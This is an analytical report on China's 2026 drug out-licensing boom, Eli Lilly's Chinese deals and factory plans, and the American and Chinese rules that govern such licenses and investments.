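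J.P. Morgan's 68% is the highest estimate, but it covers only the small group of deals that meet a $50 million threshold for upfront payments. Most Chinese licenses fall well below that. Within the group, the average upfront payment was about three times as large for Chinese deals as for the others. The data cover only six months, so a few very large payments could explain the difference. Still, it fits other signs that Chinese drugs are getting more expensive. Mark Lansdell of Evaluate told Fierce Biotech that upfront payments to Chinese companies were coming into line with those elsewhere.

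China's growing share may have come partly at the expense of licensors in other countries. Liu Chen of Locust Walk, a firm that advises on drug deals, argues that multinationals' licensing budgets are fairly stable and that Chinese companies are taking a larger part of them. World licensing rose by about $63 billion, from $188.6 billion in 2024 (Gibson Dunn's count) to $252 billion in 2025 (J.P. Morgan's), while PharmCube's Chinese total grew by $84 billion. If these counts are comparable, licensing from the rest of the world fell by about $20 billion. The total clearly grew, but the figures support Liu's view that some of the money moved to Chinese companies.

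### Was there a slowdown in 2026?

Chinese companies had already signed 38 licensing deals in 2026 by mid-February, with an average headline value of $1.3 billion, according to Reuters. That comes to about $49 billion, including $18.5 billion from AstraZeneca's license from CSPC. *China's Overseas Licensing Amount for Innovative Drugs in First Three Months* (Wu, 2026) reported that the total had passed $60 billion by March 30.

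At least four figures are available for the value of China's out-licensing deals for innovative drugs in the first half of the year. Yicai's *China's Outbound Licensing of Innovative Drugs in First Half* reported that China's drug regulator put the total at nearly $110 billion. Xinhua's *Value of China's innovative drug out-licensing deals hit new high in H1* (2026) reported that the industry ministry put it above $100 billion. PharmCube's figure was $99.7 billion, and IQVIA's, which excludes AI partnerships, was $92 billion.

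林 and Xinhua both give about $130 billion for the first three quarters, without naming who compiled the figure. Subtracting the first-half total gives an estimate for the third quarter, but the result depends on which half-year figure is right. The 2025 column below comes from 杜 and 伍.

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026, with PharmCube's half-year total | 2026, with the regulator's half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
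| January–March | $37 billion | about $60 billion | about $60 billion |
| April–June | $33 billion | about $40 billion | about $50 billion |
| July–September | $28 billion | about $30 billion | about $20 billion |
| Nine months | $97 billion | about $130 billion | about $130 billion |

On PharmCube's figure, the third quarter was slightly better than a year earlier. On the regulator's, it was more than a quarter worse.

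A later statement by the regulator helps decide between them. On September 14 it put the total for the year so far at more than $120 billion, up 36%, according to Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026). That implies about $88 billion by the same date in 2025, which fits the quarterly figures for that year. They add up to $69 billion by the end of June and $97 billion by the end of September. So the regulator's September total probably comes from a series much like PharmCube's.

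If the regulator's July figure of $110 billion for the half-year is right, companies added only about $10 billion in the next ten or eleven weeks, roughly half as much as in the same weeks of 2025. With PharmCube's half-year total of $99.7 billion, they added about $20 billion, close to the 2025 pace. PharmCube's figure is more believable, and the regulator's was probably too high or covered more kinds of deals.

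The quarterly totals still fell during 2026, but this is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. July to September was also the quietest quarter in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The CSPC deal made the first quarter of 2026 unusually high, and without it that quarter would have been about level with the second.

The upfront figures are harder to reconcile. PharmCube counted almost $5 billion in the first half, or 5% of headline value, about the same share as in 2025. The regulator's September statement put upfront payments at more than $10 billion, and *我国创新药出海再提速 今年对外授权突破1200亿美元* (戴, 2026) reported that their share of deal value had also risen. If both counts used the same definition, buyers must have promised more than $5 billion upfront between July and mid-September, at least a quarter of the headline value added in those weeks. The regulator more likely used a broader definition, perhaps one that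 includes share purchases or early milestone payments. Until it publishes its method, PharmCube's figure is safer to compare with 2025.

The 2026 total has almost certainly passed the 2025 record by now. At the end of September it was about $6 billion short, and companies signed $39 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If they match that in the last quarter of 2026, the year's total will be about $170 billion. That would be a rise of a quarter, less than the 40–50% growth that Tony Ren of Macquarie Capital predicted in February.

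### Licenses into China

Chinese companies also buy rights to foreign drugs, but on a far smaller scale. They had signed six such deals in 2026 by late November, with a total headline value of just over $2 billion, about twice the 2025 value, according to PharmCube figures in Yicai's *Chinese Drugmakers' Potential In-Licensing Deals to Likely Double to Over USD2 Billion* (2026). The out-licensing deals Chinese companies had signed by the end of September were worth about 65 times as much as these six.

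Most of the incoming drugs are already in trials and fill gaps in the buyer's product range. Amoytop Biotech, which sells a hepatitis B medicine, agreed to pay up to $445 million for an American company's hepatitis B drug candidate. Such licenses can pay off. Zai Lab bought the Chinese rights to the cancer drug niraparib in 2016, and the drug brought in $189 million in 2025.

The 65-to-1 ratio overstates the imbalance in the medicines themselves. A license into China usually covers one country, while many licenses out of China cover most of the world, so the rights for China would cost less even for an equally good drug. Large foreign drugmakers also tend to sell their products in China through their own subsidiaries. Those sales can be worth billions of dollars, but they don't appear in these totals because they require no license to a Chinese company.

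## What Lilly and other multinationals are buying in China

On March 11, 2026, less than three weeks before the Insilico deal, Lilly announced a plan to invest $3 billion in China over ten years. The plan is separate from the deal, though the sums are similar, and most of the money is for producing Lilly's own obesity pill for Chinese patients. Lilly makes and sells medicines in China, licenses drugs from Chinese companies, and pays Chinese companies to look for new ones. The licenses and the research are part of an industry-wide search for new products, which has become more urgent because old patents are expiring.

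### The patent cliff

When the patents on a drugmaker's main products expire, rivals can sell cheaper copies and its sales may fall sharply, which the industry calls a patent cliff. Xinhua's report on foreign drugmakers in China cites industry estimates that patent expiries between 2025 and 2030 put about $236 billion at risk. Nearly 70 blockbusters, drugs that sell at least $1 billion a year, lose protection in that period. That is about $3.4 billion per drug, so the estimate probably refers to yearly sales. The loss will likely be smaller because some patients stay on the original drug.

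A few products account for much of the risk. China Innovation Watch lists two cancer drugs, Merck's pembrolizumab and Bristol Myers Squibb's nivolumab, among the most exposed. It also cites figures from Nature on the 168 new drugs that the 20 largest companies brought to approval between 2011 and 2020, of which 36 earned 70% of the sales. An average new drug therefore can't replace a lost blockbuster, and a company needs many candidates to have a good chance of finding another.

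Finding drug candidates in-house is expensive. At the American costs and failure rates given earlier, a company spends an average of about $60 million on each candidate, including the search for the molecule and any trials it reaches. About 4.5% of candidates win approval, so each approved drug costs roughly $1.3 billion, not counting the cost of tying up money for a decade or more. This estimate is rough and combines figures from different sources, but most of the cost clearly comes from candidates that fail.

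Time is a bigger problem for companies whose patents expire soon. China Innovation Watch says developing a drug in-house takes 10 to 15 years, compared with five or fewer for a licensed drug already in Phase 2 or 3. That helps explain why Takeda paid Innovent, a drugmaker in Suzhou, $1.2 billion upfront in 2025, including $100 million for Innovent shares. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, Takeda got one drug in Phase 2, one in Phase 3 and an option on another in Phase 1.

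Buyers of preclinical drugs must be preparing for patent expiries after 2030 or trying to enter new fields. Clinical development takes about ten years, so a preclinical drug licensed in 2026 would reach patients in 2036 or later, too late to offset the 2025–2030 expiries.

### Lilly has more time and more money

Lilly is in a better position than Merck or Bristol Myers Squibb because the main American patent on tirzepatide, the active ingredient in its weight-loss injection Zepbound, should last until about 2036. Any Insilico drugs that succeed could reach the market at about the time Lilly needs to replace tirzepatide.

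Lilly's revenue was $24.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper. At that rate, the $115 million it agreed to pay Insilico upfront is less than half a day's revenue. BioSpace's *Lilly bets $3B to add China's Haisco to growing list of partners* reported that by early June, Lilly had committed at least $29 billion to deals in 2026, including payments that may never come due.

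The deals add to Lilly's own research rather than replacing it. Lilly spent $3.8 billion on research and development in the last quarter of 2025, 26% more than a year earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly, Innovent pen $8.8B oncology, immunology collab that 'moves beyond traditional licensing'*.

Other buyers are under more pressure. In September 2026, after several failed trials, Novartis shares had their biggest fall since 1987, according to Ya Libnan's *Big Pharma’s China deals worth billions* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Within weeks, Novartis licensed a drug from the Chinese company Abogen. Novo Nordisk, which is losing ground to Lilly in obesity drugs, licensed an early-stage pill from Hengrui for up to $2.6 billion.

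### Are Chinese drugs still cheap?

The average upfront payment for a Chinese license was $52 million in 2022 and had more than tripled by early 2026, according to Evaluate figures reported by Fierce Biotech. Chuan Sun, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, said in Nikkei Asia's *Global drugmakers eye more China biotech deals after record year* that many Chinese biotechnology companies are no longer short of cash and can bargain harder. Sun represented one Chinese company in 2021 and again in 2025, and got much better terms the second time.

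South Korean drugs may now be cheaper to license than Chinese ones. Eight Korean licensing deals in the first half of 2026 averaged less than $50 million upfront, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Despite Similar Promising Technologies, Upfront Payments Are Only One-Third of China’s* (2026). The comparison doesn't adjust for stage of development, so part of the gap could be because the Chinese drugs were further along.

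Three of Lilly's contracts can be compared more closely because each pays for research on up to five targets. Lycia Therapeutics, an American company, received $35 million upfront and could earn more than $1.6 billion in milestone payments, according to Lycia's law firm, Fenwick. In 2026 Lilly offered two Chinese companies, Haisco and InnoCare, considerably more.

| Partner | Early payments per target | Headline value per target |
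|---|---|---|
| Lycia, United States | $7 million | about $330 million |
| Haisco, China | $17 million | about $610 million |
| InnoCare, China | up to $20 million | about $670 million |

The Lycia deal is older, and the Chinese figures include some early milestone payments as well as the upfront money. Even so, these deals show no sign that Lilly gets a discount in China. Lilly paid even less upfront for an Alzheimer's drug from AlzeCure, a Swedish company. Pinching (2026), in *Alzecure enters collaboration and with Lilly for Alzheimer’s project*, reported that Lilly paid $10 million for worldwide rights, in a deal that could exceed $1 billion.

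Buying a whole company costs far more than licensing a drug. Lilly's acquisition of Orna Therapeutics, whose cell therapies were still preclinical, was worth $2.4 billion, about 21 times what Lilly paid Insilico upfront. Lilly bought Kelonia Therapeutics, another cell therapy developer, for $7 billion. An acquisition also includes the company's staff, technology and all future drugs, and part of the price may depend on results. A license therefore isn't necessarily cheaper per drug, but the buyer risks less money at the start and can often end the agreement.

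Many Chinese companies wouldn't want to be acquired anyway. According to BioSpace's *No longer a bargain pool, Chinese biotechs command higher premiums* (2026), many aim to become full-scale drugmakers and use upfront payments to fund their other drugs, while American companies more often hope to be acquired.

China's cost advantage is mostly in laboratory work, and the seller keeps much of the savings. By the earlier estimates, finding a candidate and completing its preclinical work costs about $13 million in China and $40 million in the United States. For $115 million, Lilly could have paid for almost three candidates at American costs. If its contract with Insilico covers only one or two existing drugs and little new research, Lilly paid more than it would have cost to develop its own, but saved up to four years.

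### A factory plan for the Chinese market

The $3 billion plan is mainly meant to supply China with orforglipron, a daily GLP-1 pill, and has little to do with what is described above. In a late-stage trial, overweight adults without diabetes on the highest dose lost 12.4% of their body weight over 72 weeks, Reuters reported.

Lilly will expand its Suzhou plant, add pill production in Beijing and hire Chinese contract manufacturers, according to *Lilly to Invest USD3 Billion in China Over Next Decade* (Lin, 2026). Suzhou will keep expanding its production of injections, so Beijing seems to be the more important of Lilly's own sites for the pill.

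Lilly also agreed to put $200 million into improving the production technology of Pharmaron, a Beijing contract company that will make Lilly's drug orforglipron. Lilly announced this separately on the same day, so it is unclear whether the $200 million is part of the $3 billion. Pharmaron earns money by making the drug and doesn't give Lilly rights to any Pharmaron drug, so the agreement isn't a license and doesn't belong in the totals for Chinese out-licensing.

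Spread evenly over ten years, $3 billion is $300 million a year, or about 0.3% of Lilly's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In its November news release, the company described the investment as "up to" $3 billion, so the final sum could be smaller. Lilly's total investment in China, including the new plan, is nearly $6 billion, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly continues to invest in China to strengthen local production* (2026). Lilly had therefore yet to spend about half of that total when it announced the plan.

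Lilly is spending much more on American plants. A factory in Houston will cost about $6.5 billion and one in Huntsville, Alabama, about $6 billion, each at least twice the cost of the ten-year plan for China. Both will make active ingredients, the substances in a medicine that treat the disease, while the Chinese plan is mainly for finished pills. Lilly is also spending $1.2 billion to expand in Puerto Rico. According to BioPharma Dive, its planned American investment totals $50 billion, so the Chinese plan is about 6% as large.

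AstraZeneca has promised to invest more in China, $15 billion by 2030, though its plan also includes research. Not every company is expanding there. In September 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb agreed to sell its 60% stake in a Chinese joint venture that owned a factory in Shanghai.

Edita Hamzic, an analyst at GlobalData, says making pills in China reduces reliance on imports, shortens delivery times and makes it easier to follow Chinese labeling rules. It could also help Lilly avoid the shortages that both it and Novo Nordisk had with their injections.

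China's drug regulator approved orforglipron for long-term weight management on November 12, 2026. It was the first GLP-1 weight-loss pill approved in the country, according to Reuters' *Eli Lilly becomes first drugmaker to have a GLP-1 weight-loss pill approved* (2026). Lilly had expected a decision between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The regulator is still reviewing the pill for type 2 diabetes. Lilly hadn't announced a price or launch date at the time of the approval.

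China approved Lilly's pill for adults with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of at least 30, or at least 27 if they also have a weight-related condition, according to Global Times' *China approves first oral GLP-1 weight-loss drug* (2026). Chinese guidelines use lower limits, defining obesity as a BMI of 28 or more and overweight as 24 to 28. In October, the regulator widened the approval for Novo Nordisk's injection to match those limits. An otherwise healthy person with a BMI of 29 could therefore get Novo Nordisk's injection but not Lilly's pill.

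An early start in China could still be valuable to Lilly, because its pill, orforglipron, has sold slowly so far. It brought in $184 million worldwide in the third quarter, compared with about $810 million for Novo Nordisk's Wegovy pill, which went on sale in the United States first. Novo Nordisk, Hengrui and Huadong Medicine have applied to sell weight-loss pills in China. J.P. Morgan's Yang Huang expects yearly Chinese sales of GLP-1 drugs for weight loss to grow from roughly $500 million now to about $4.5 billion within five to seven years.

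### Research on drugs that don't exist yet

Lilly's biggest Chinese deal of 2026 is with Innovent. Under the agreement of February 8, Innovent will develop new cancer and immune-disease drugs from initial concept through Phase 2, running the trials in China. Lilly has exclusive rights outside Greater China, and Innovent keeps the rights inside it. Innovent (2026) reported a $350 million upfront payment, up to about $8.5 billion in milestone payments, and royalties on sales outside Greater China. The companies haven't disclosed the targets or the number of drugs.

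This was Lilly's seventh agreement with Innovent. In one of the earlier deals, Innovent instead licensed the Chinese rights to the obesity drug mazdutide from Lilly, and China approved the drug in June 2025. Another involved sintilimab, a cancer drug that Lilly later returned to Innovent.

The division of work in Lilly's deal with Innovent is more unusual than the price. Sami (2026) argues in *Innovent-Lilly $8.5B deal signals new China inflection point* that moving Phase 2 cancer research to China could change how multinationals find drugs. Most drugs fail before Phase 3, so Lilly benefits from waiting for Innovent to rule out the failures before starting its own large trials.

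The $350 million upfront payment may be partly a research budget. Taking a drug from the first search to the end of Phase 1 in China costs about $16 million by the earlier estimates. If a Phase 2 trial there costs half as much as an American one, the total through Phase 2 is about $26 million, and the payment would cover around 13 drugs. Innovent did not specify in its announcement who pays for the trials, so Lilly may owe more. Lilly may also have to repeat some of the work, because American regulators can reject an application that relies only on data from Chinese patients.

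InnoCare, a Beijing company that sells a blood cancer drug, signed a narrower research agreement with Lilly on September 24. InnoCare will find and develop compounds against up to five targets. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Cancer Drug Developer InnoCare, Eli Lilly Ink Deal* (2026), it could receive up to $100 million in upfront and near-term milestone payments and about $3.25 billion in later ones, plus single-digit royalties. The $100 million includes milestones, so Lilly owes less than that for signing alone. *Lilly forges $3.35bn alliance with China's InnoCare* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reported that the companies have not named any diseases.

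A year earlier, InnoCare had licensed two preclinical candidates to Zenas BioPharma, a smaller company than Lilly, along with rights to its approved blood cancer drug, orelabrutinib, for other diseases. Zenas offered up to $100 million in upfront and near-term payments, the same amount Lilly was willing to pay for drugs that don't exist yet. Zenas also offered up to seven million of its own shares.

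The Lilly deal did not impress investors. InnoCare's Shanghai shares fell 10.6% on the day of the announcement, while the city's main index fell 1.2%.

Lilly's June agreement with Haisco is very similar. Haisco will find molecules for up to five programs, and Lilly will take over before the final preclinical studies needed for an IND application. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly locks in 5-program R&D pact with China’s Haisco* put the upfront and near-term payments at $87 million and the later milestones at up to $2.97 billion. Depending on the program, Lilly gets worldwide rights or rights outside Greater China.

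Two other Chinese companies signed research deals with Lilly in 2026. PepLib searches its collections of peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, and gives Lilly the best ones, according to Han Kun (2026). Abbisko works on targets that Lilly chooses, in a deal worth up to $1.9 billion, Caijing (2026) reported.

### Why pay so early?

One reason is that research contracts commit a large drugmaker to very little spending. The early payments to Innovent, Insilico, Haisco and InnoCare total about $650 million, out of a combined headline value of $18 billion. That $650 million equals about two and a half days of Lilly's revenue.

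The Haisco and InnoCare deals cover up to ten targets for at most $187 million in early payments. If every target produces a candidate, each candidate has a 4.5% chance of approval, and the failures are independent, Lilly has about a 37% chance of getting at least one approved drug. The real chance is probably lower, because some searches will never produce a candidate. Lilly would also have to pay for the trials and the milestones, but one very successful drug could pay for all the searches.

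Competition for existing drugs is another reason to order research early. Jane Wu of J.P. Morgan told Shanghai Securities News that several multinationals sometimes pursue the same Chinese medicine. Drugs that already have good data can be expensive. In early 2026, AbbVie agreed to pay RemeGen $650 million upfront for one cancer drug, according to Oncology Pipeline's *Licensing analysis* (2026). By ordering research on a target before a drug exists, Lilly avoids bidding against other companies, gets first claim on the result, and can pick targets that suit its own plans.

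Buyers also want lasting access to Chinese laboratories. *A Strategic Playbook for Chinese Biotech Cross-Border Deals* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a shift from buying single molecules to securing a company's whole set of drug-discovery tools. That makes sense if the main advantage is speed, since a license to a finished molecule doesn't help the buyer develop the next one faster. But law firms earn fees from complicated deals, so the guide may overstate the shift, and many Chinese licenses still cover a single drug.

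Lilly also buys this kind of research outside China. On December 1, 2026, it signed a research deal worth more than $1 billion with Biolojic Design, an Israeli company it had worked with before (Taylor, 2026, *Lilly arms itself with multibodies via $1B pact with existing partner*). China's large share of such deals may partly reflect a shortage of early-stage drugs elsewhere. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) argues that investors in the United States and other markets underfund them.

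The main weakness of these contracts is that the buyer can't inspect a drug before paying. The buyer has to judge the seller by past work, which may be why Lilly often returns to companies it knows. Innovent, Abbisko and Insilico had all worked with Lilly before 2026.

### How the Insilico deal compares

The table sets the Insilico contract beside other large licenses from China. The upfront shares are calculated from the disclosed payments.

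| Deal | What the buyer gets | Upfront | Later payments, at most | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeda–Innovent, 2025 | Drugs in Phases 2 and 3, with an option on one in Phase 1 | $1.2 billion | $10.2 billion | 10.5% |
| AstraZeneca–CSPC, January 2026 | A group of obesity and diabetes drugs in development | $1.2 billion | $17.3 billion | 6.5% |
| Lilly–Insilico, March 2026 | Preclinical pills and new research | $115 million | $2.6 billion | 4.2% |
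| Novartis–Abogen, October 2026 | An early-stage drug for autoimmune disease, with options on others | $575 million | $7.2 billion | 7.4% |
| Bayer–Hansoh, late 2026 | One experimental cancer drug | $150 million | $3.1 billion | 4.6% |

Takeda paid the largest share upfront, as one would expect for drugs that already had results from patients. But stage doesn't fully explain the differences in upfront payments. Novartis paid five times as much upfront for Abogen's drug as Lilly paid Insilico, even though Abogen's drug was also at an early stage. The drug is made of messenger RNA, which carries instructions for cells to make a protein, and Novartis also got the right to license other drugs based on the same technology. Novartis's need for new products after the failed trials may have raised the price further.

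Insilico's upfront share is close to Innovent's 4.0% in its 2026 deal with Lilly and above the roughly 3% that Haisco and InnoCare could receive early. Lilly's choice of targets and the secrecy about diseases are also typical of its research deals.

The size of Insilico's upfront payment is more surprising. InnoCare could get up to $100 million early without handing over any existing drug, while Insilico's $115 million also covers a group of preclinical molecules. Lilly may have put a fairly low price on those molecules, or ordered less new research from Insilico than from InnoCare. But InnoCare's maximum includes milestone payments it may never earn, so the difference in guaranteed money is probably larger than $15 million.

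Insilico may have better royalties than Haisco and InnoCare, which will get single-digit rates. Its usual range extends into the mid-teens. If Lilly is paying near the top of that range, the royalties could make up for a modest upfront payment, but only if a drug reaches the market.

The least common feature of the contract is that it gives Lilly worldwide rights. Innovent and Hansoh kept the rights in China, and Haisco kept them for some of its programs. Those companies had more reason to keep their home market. Innovent, for example, sells 16 products and had about $1.7 billion in product revenue in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Innovent Deepens Eli Lilly Tie-Up With Potential $8.9 Billion Drug Deal* (2026). Insilico has no approved drug and would have to find a partner or build a sales force to sell one in China.

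Lilly already has a sales force in China and is now adding pill production there. The drugs it licensed from Insilico are all oral, so if any win approval in the late 2030s, Lilly could make them for Chinese patients in the plants it is expanding for orforglipron.

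## What American and Chinese rules allow

As of early December 2026, no American law stops a company like Lilly from licensing a drug from China, and Chinese law lets companies license most drugs abroad after some paperwork. Both governments proposed tighter rules in October. The American proposal would restrict investment in Chinese biotechnology companies but not ordinary licensing. The Chinese proposal would limit exports of a few advanced technologies.

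| American measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment program | Americans, American companies and the foreign companies they control | Investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies | In force since January 2025 |
| Treasury proposal under the COINS Act | The same | Would add biotechnology and widen the AI limits | Open for comment until December 7 |
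| BIOSECURE Act | Federal agencies, their contractors and recipients of federal money | Equipment and services from named Chinese biotechnology companies | Law since December 2025, but the ban has not started |
| Biotech Investment National Security Act | The same as the outbound program | Would add drug licenses to the Treasury's review | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
| Justice Department data rule | Americans and American companies | Large sets of health and genetic data about Americans | In force since April 2025 |

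### The outbound investment law

The outbound program began with an executive order in August 2023. The Treasury bans some investments in Chinese technology companies and requires investors to report others. It received about 100 reports in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In October 2026 it imposed the program's first penalty, fining a company called Amidi $200,000 for not reporting that a foreign business Amidi controlled had put $92,478 into a Chinese AI company.

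President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act on December 18, 2025. The act wrote this program into law and extended it to more countries and technologies. According to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), the act has no effect until the Treasury issues new regulations, which it must do by March 13, 2027. Congress named five fields, including AI and semiconductors, and let the Treasury secretary add others. Secretary Scott Bessent used that power to add biotechnology to the draft regulations of October 22, 2026.

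The draft would ban American investment in Chinese companies that use "a biological system", or any part of one, to modify, enhance, produce or control certain materials. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) lists these materials, which include toxins, explosives and nearly every kind of pharmaceutical compound, from small molecules and vaccines to antibodies and gene therapies. The ban would also cover brain-computer interfaces and biomanufacturing equipment. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the prohibitions unusually broad for this administration.

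The draft would also ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. The current program bans such investment only if the system is built for certain uses or trained with very large amounts of computing power, and requires reports for some other systems.

The new rules would not be retroactive, and the current program stays in force until the Treasury finalizes them, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

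### Why licenses escape and NewCos may not

The COINS Act regulates investments, including buying shares, making loans that can convert into shares, and forming joint ventures, according to Pillsbury's *FY2026 NDAA Statutory Framework Outbound Investment Restrictions*. A company that takes a license for cash acquires rights to a drug but no ownership of the licensor. *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites an analysis by the law firm Sidley that deals paid in cash, milestone payments and royalties would remain legal.

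For the Chinese company, a licensing deal and an equity investment may differ little. A $50 million upfront payment provides as much money for its laboratories as a $50 million share purchase. The Treasury treats them differently because investors often bring "intangible benefits" that help a company succeed, such as advice and contacts. But a licensing partner can also pass on a good deal of know-how, so the economic difference is less clear than the legal one.

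A NewCo usually combines a license with an investment. Suppose a Boston fund and a Chinese drugmaker set up a company in Delaware. The fund contributes $80 million, and the drugmaker contributes a license and receives 25% of the shares. The NewCo is American, and the drugmaker's stake is below the 50% that would trigger the act's ownership test. However, the existing program also covers joint ventures with a Chinese partner, wherever they are located. If the Treasury treats the NewCo as one of these, the fund can't take part.

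A licensing deal can also give a Chinese company a stake in an American one. Zenas BioPharma, for example, offered InnoCare some of its own shares as part of the price of a license. Such a deal isn't obviously an American investment in China. RA Capital, an American investment firm, has written a letter asking the Treasury to confirm that Chinese drugmakers may receive minority stakes. More than 50 people signed it, according to AsiaOne's *Proposed US curbs force rethink of China biotech deals* (2026), which carries a Reuters report of December 3.

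Many purchases of listed shares would remain legal. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the proposal applies only above $50,000 and excludes many financial investments, including stock purchases. An American pension fund could probably still buy Insilico's shares on the Hong Kong exchange, but a venture capital firm could not buy new shares in a private company in Suzhou.

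The advisory firm Arcstone looked at 56 China-related drug licensing deals since January 2025 that involved at least $50 million in cash and equity. At least nine, or 16%, had a structure that the Treasury might question. Large drugmakers mostly pay cash, so the proposal would mainly affect venture investors and the small companies they finance.

Some investors have already changed their plans. Samsara BioCapital had considered a joint venture with a Chinese company and is now looking at other structures. RA Capital negotiates a second version of each deal in case the final rule forbids shares. The investment bank Locust Walk told Reuters that its Chinese clients may drop the equity from two deals. Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact as Proposed US Curbs Cloud Equity Deals* found that Chinese drugmakers expect ordinary licensing to continue largely as before.

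### Contracts with named companies

The BIOSECURE Act became law in the same defense bill as the COINS Act. It bars federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern". Agencies also may not hire a contractor that would use such equipment or services to carry out the contract, and recipients of federal grants and loans may not spend the money on them. Morgan Lewis' *US China Biotech Transactions* (2026) notes that the act directly covers only government procurement, not private licenses.

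The companies of concern will include biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies and others that the White House budget office names. The Pentagon added several prominent biotechnology firms to its list in June 2026. The budget office has until December 18 to publish its own list. In late October, WilmerHale still described that list as forthcoming. The ban starts only after the government writes guidance and amends its purchasing regulations, which could take until 2028.

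The act could still affect licensing. A drugmaker that sells to the Department of Veterans Affairs may not want a listed contractor to make its medicine, even if that contractor is the cheapest. If a company is listed, the Treasury's draft would also ban some investments in it that investors would otherwise only need to report.

### The bill that would cover licenses

The Biotech Investment National Security Act (BINSA) would close the gap that the Treasury's draft leaves. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, introduced it on June 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version on August 6.

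The bill defines biotechnology to include drug development, drug discovery platforms, the ability to run clinical research, and the related patents and know-how, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2 Tracks, 1 Enterprise Strategy*. The Treasury would have to review certain drug licenses from Chinese companies, as well as joint ventures and share purchases. BioCentury's *Congressional concern growing over integration of Chinese, U.S. biopharma* (2026) reports that the bill aims to prevent American companies from licensing Chinese drugs but would leave the Treasury to decide which deals to prohibit. The law could therefore lead to anything from a reporting requirement to a near-total ban.

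The Treasury would have a year after enactment to write the rules. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, found nothing in the House version that would make the law retroactive. Congress had not passed the bill by early December, and drugmakers are lobbying hard against such limits. According to Morgan Lewis, drugmakers won an exemption for licensing in the 2018 law that expanded reviews of foreign investment in the United States.

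### Health and genetic data about Americans

The Justice Department's rule limits what data American companies may give to people and businesses connected to China, including Hong Kong. It applies when a company handles genomes from more than 100 people within a year, health records from more than 10,000, or some other types of molecular data, such as measurements of gene activity, from more than 1,000. The rule applies even if the company removes names or encrypts the data.

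Above those thresholds, an American company may not sell or license the data to a Chinese business. It also may not give a Chinese business access to bulk genetic data or to human samples from which someone could derive it. A company can share bulk health records under a service, employment or investment contract if it follows federal security requirements.

The rule exempts clinical trials that the FDA regulates and data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a drug. It also excludes openly published data. Without these exemptions, a company could hardly run the same trial in both countries. The rule matters more for early research, when scientists may search the genomes of thousands of patients for a new drug target.

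### What a Chinese licensor must file

Chinese rules on licensing apply mainly to what leaves the country. The table shows the usual filings for an out-licensing deal.

| What leaves China | What the licensor has to do | Relevance to a preclinical pill |
|---|---|---|
| Patent rights and know-how | Register the contract, or get an export license first if the technology is restricted | Usually registration only |
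| An invention made in China | Ask for a secrecy review before applying for a foreign patent | Yes |
| Human tissue, blood or cells | Get approval from the health authorities | Rare |
| Human gene data | Report the transfer and file a copy; some data also need a security review | Only if the research used such data |
| Trial patients' personal data | File a standard contract, get certified or pass a security assessment | None until trials begin |

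China's government classifies technology exports as prohibited, restricted or free. Most drugs are in the free group, so the licensor signs the contract and registers it with the commerce authorities. For restricted technology, the licensor needs the government's consent before negotiating in detail and a license before the contract takes effect. The restricted list already includes some AI methods, such as algorithms for personalized recommendations, so the owner of drug design software has more to check than the owner of an ordinary drug.

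China's rules on human genetic resources cover samples that contain human genes and the genetic data obtained from them. Detailed rules from 2023 exclude ordinary clinical results, scans and protein measurements. A foreign organization may not collect or store Chinese samples itself and must work with a Chinese hospital or company. If the samples stay in China and the trial is meant to win Chinese approval for a drug, the partners generally only have to notify the authorities. Sending the gene sequences of more than 500 people abroad requires a security review.

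Chinese genetic rules count a company in China as foreign if foreign owners control it, for example by holding at least half of its shares. Insilico's Shanghai subsidiary belongs to a Cayman Islands parent, so it is probably foreign under these rules, even though American rules may treat it as Chinese.

Health records also count as sensitive personal information. Under 2024 rules, a company that sends abroad such records on fewer than 10,000 people in a year generally uses a standard contract or gets certified. Above that number, it needs a security assessment by the internet regulator. A single trial would normally stay well below the limit, even in Phase 3.

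A Chinese licensor that takes shares in a NewCo faces more requirements than one that only licenses a drug, because it is investing abroad. Law360's *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk* describes a new regulation with broad security reviews and penalties, including personal liability. Morgan Lewis interprets the regulation as generally not affecting pure licenses but treating NewCo shares and joint ventures differently. NewCos could therefore face regulatory problems with both the American and Chinese governments.

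### China's own proposal

On October 16, 2026, six days before the Treasury's announcement, China proposed banning or restricting exports of several drug technologies. Liu (2026) reported in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* that the draft targets foreign purchases of platforms, the tools a company uses to make many drugs. It covers platforms for cell and gene therapy and for siRNA, short strands of RNA that switch off chosen genes. It also covers research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

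The draft has already delayed at least one deal. An American-backed company paused talks over a preclinical gene therapy for kidney disease because it feared that China would forbid the export. The talks later resumed, AsiaOne reported. A single finished gene therapy may be exportable even if the platform behind it is not, but buyers can't rely on that until they see the final text.

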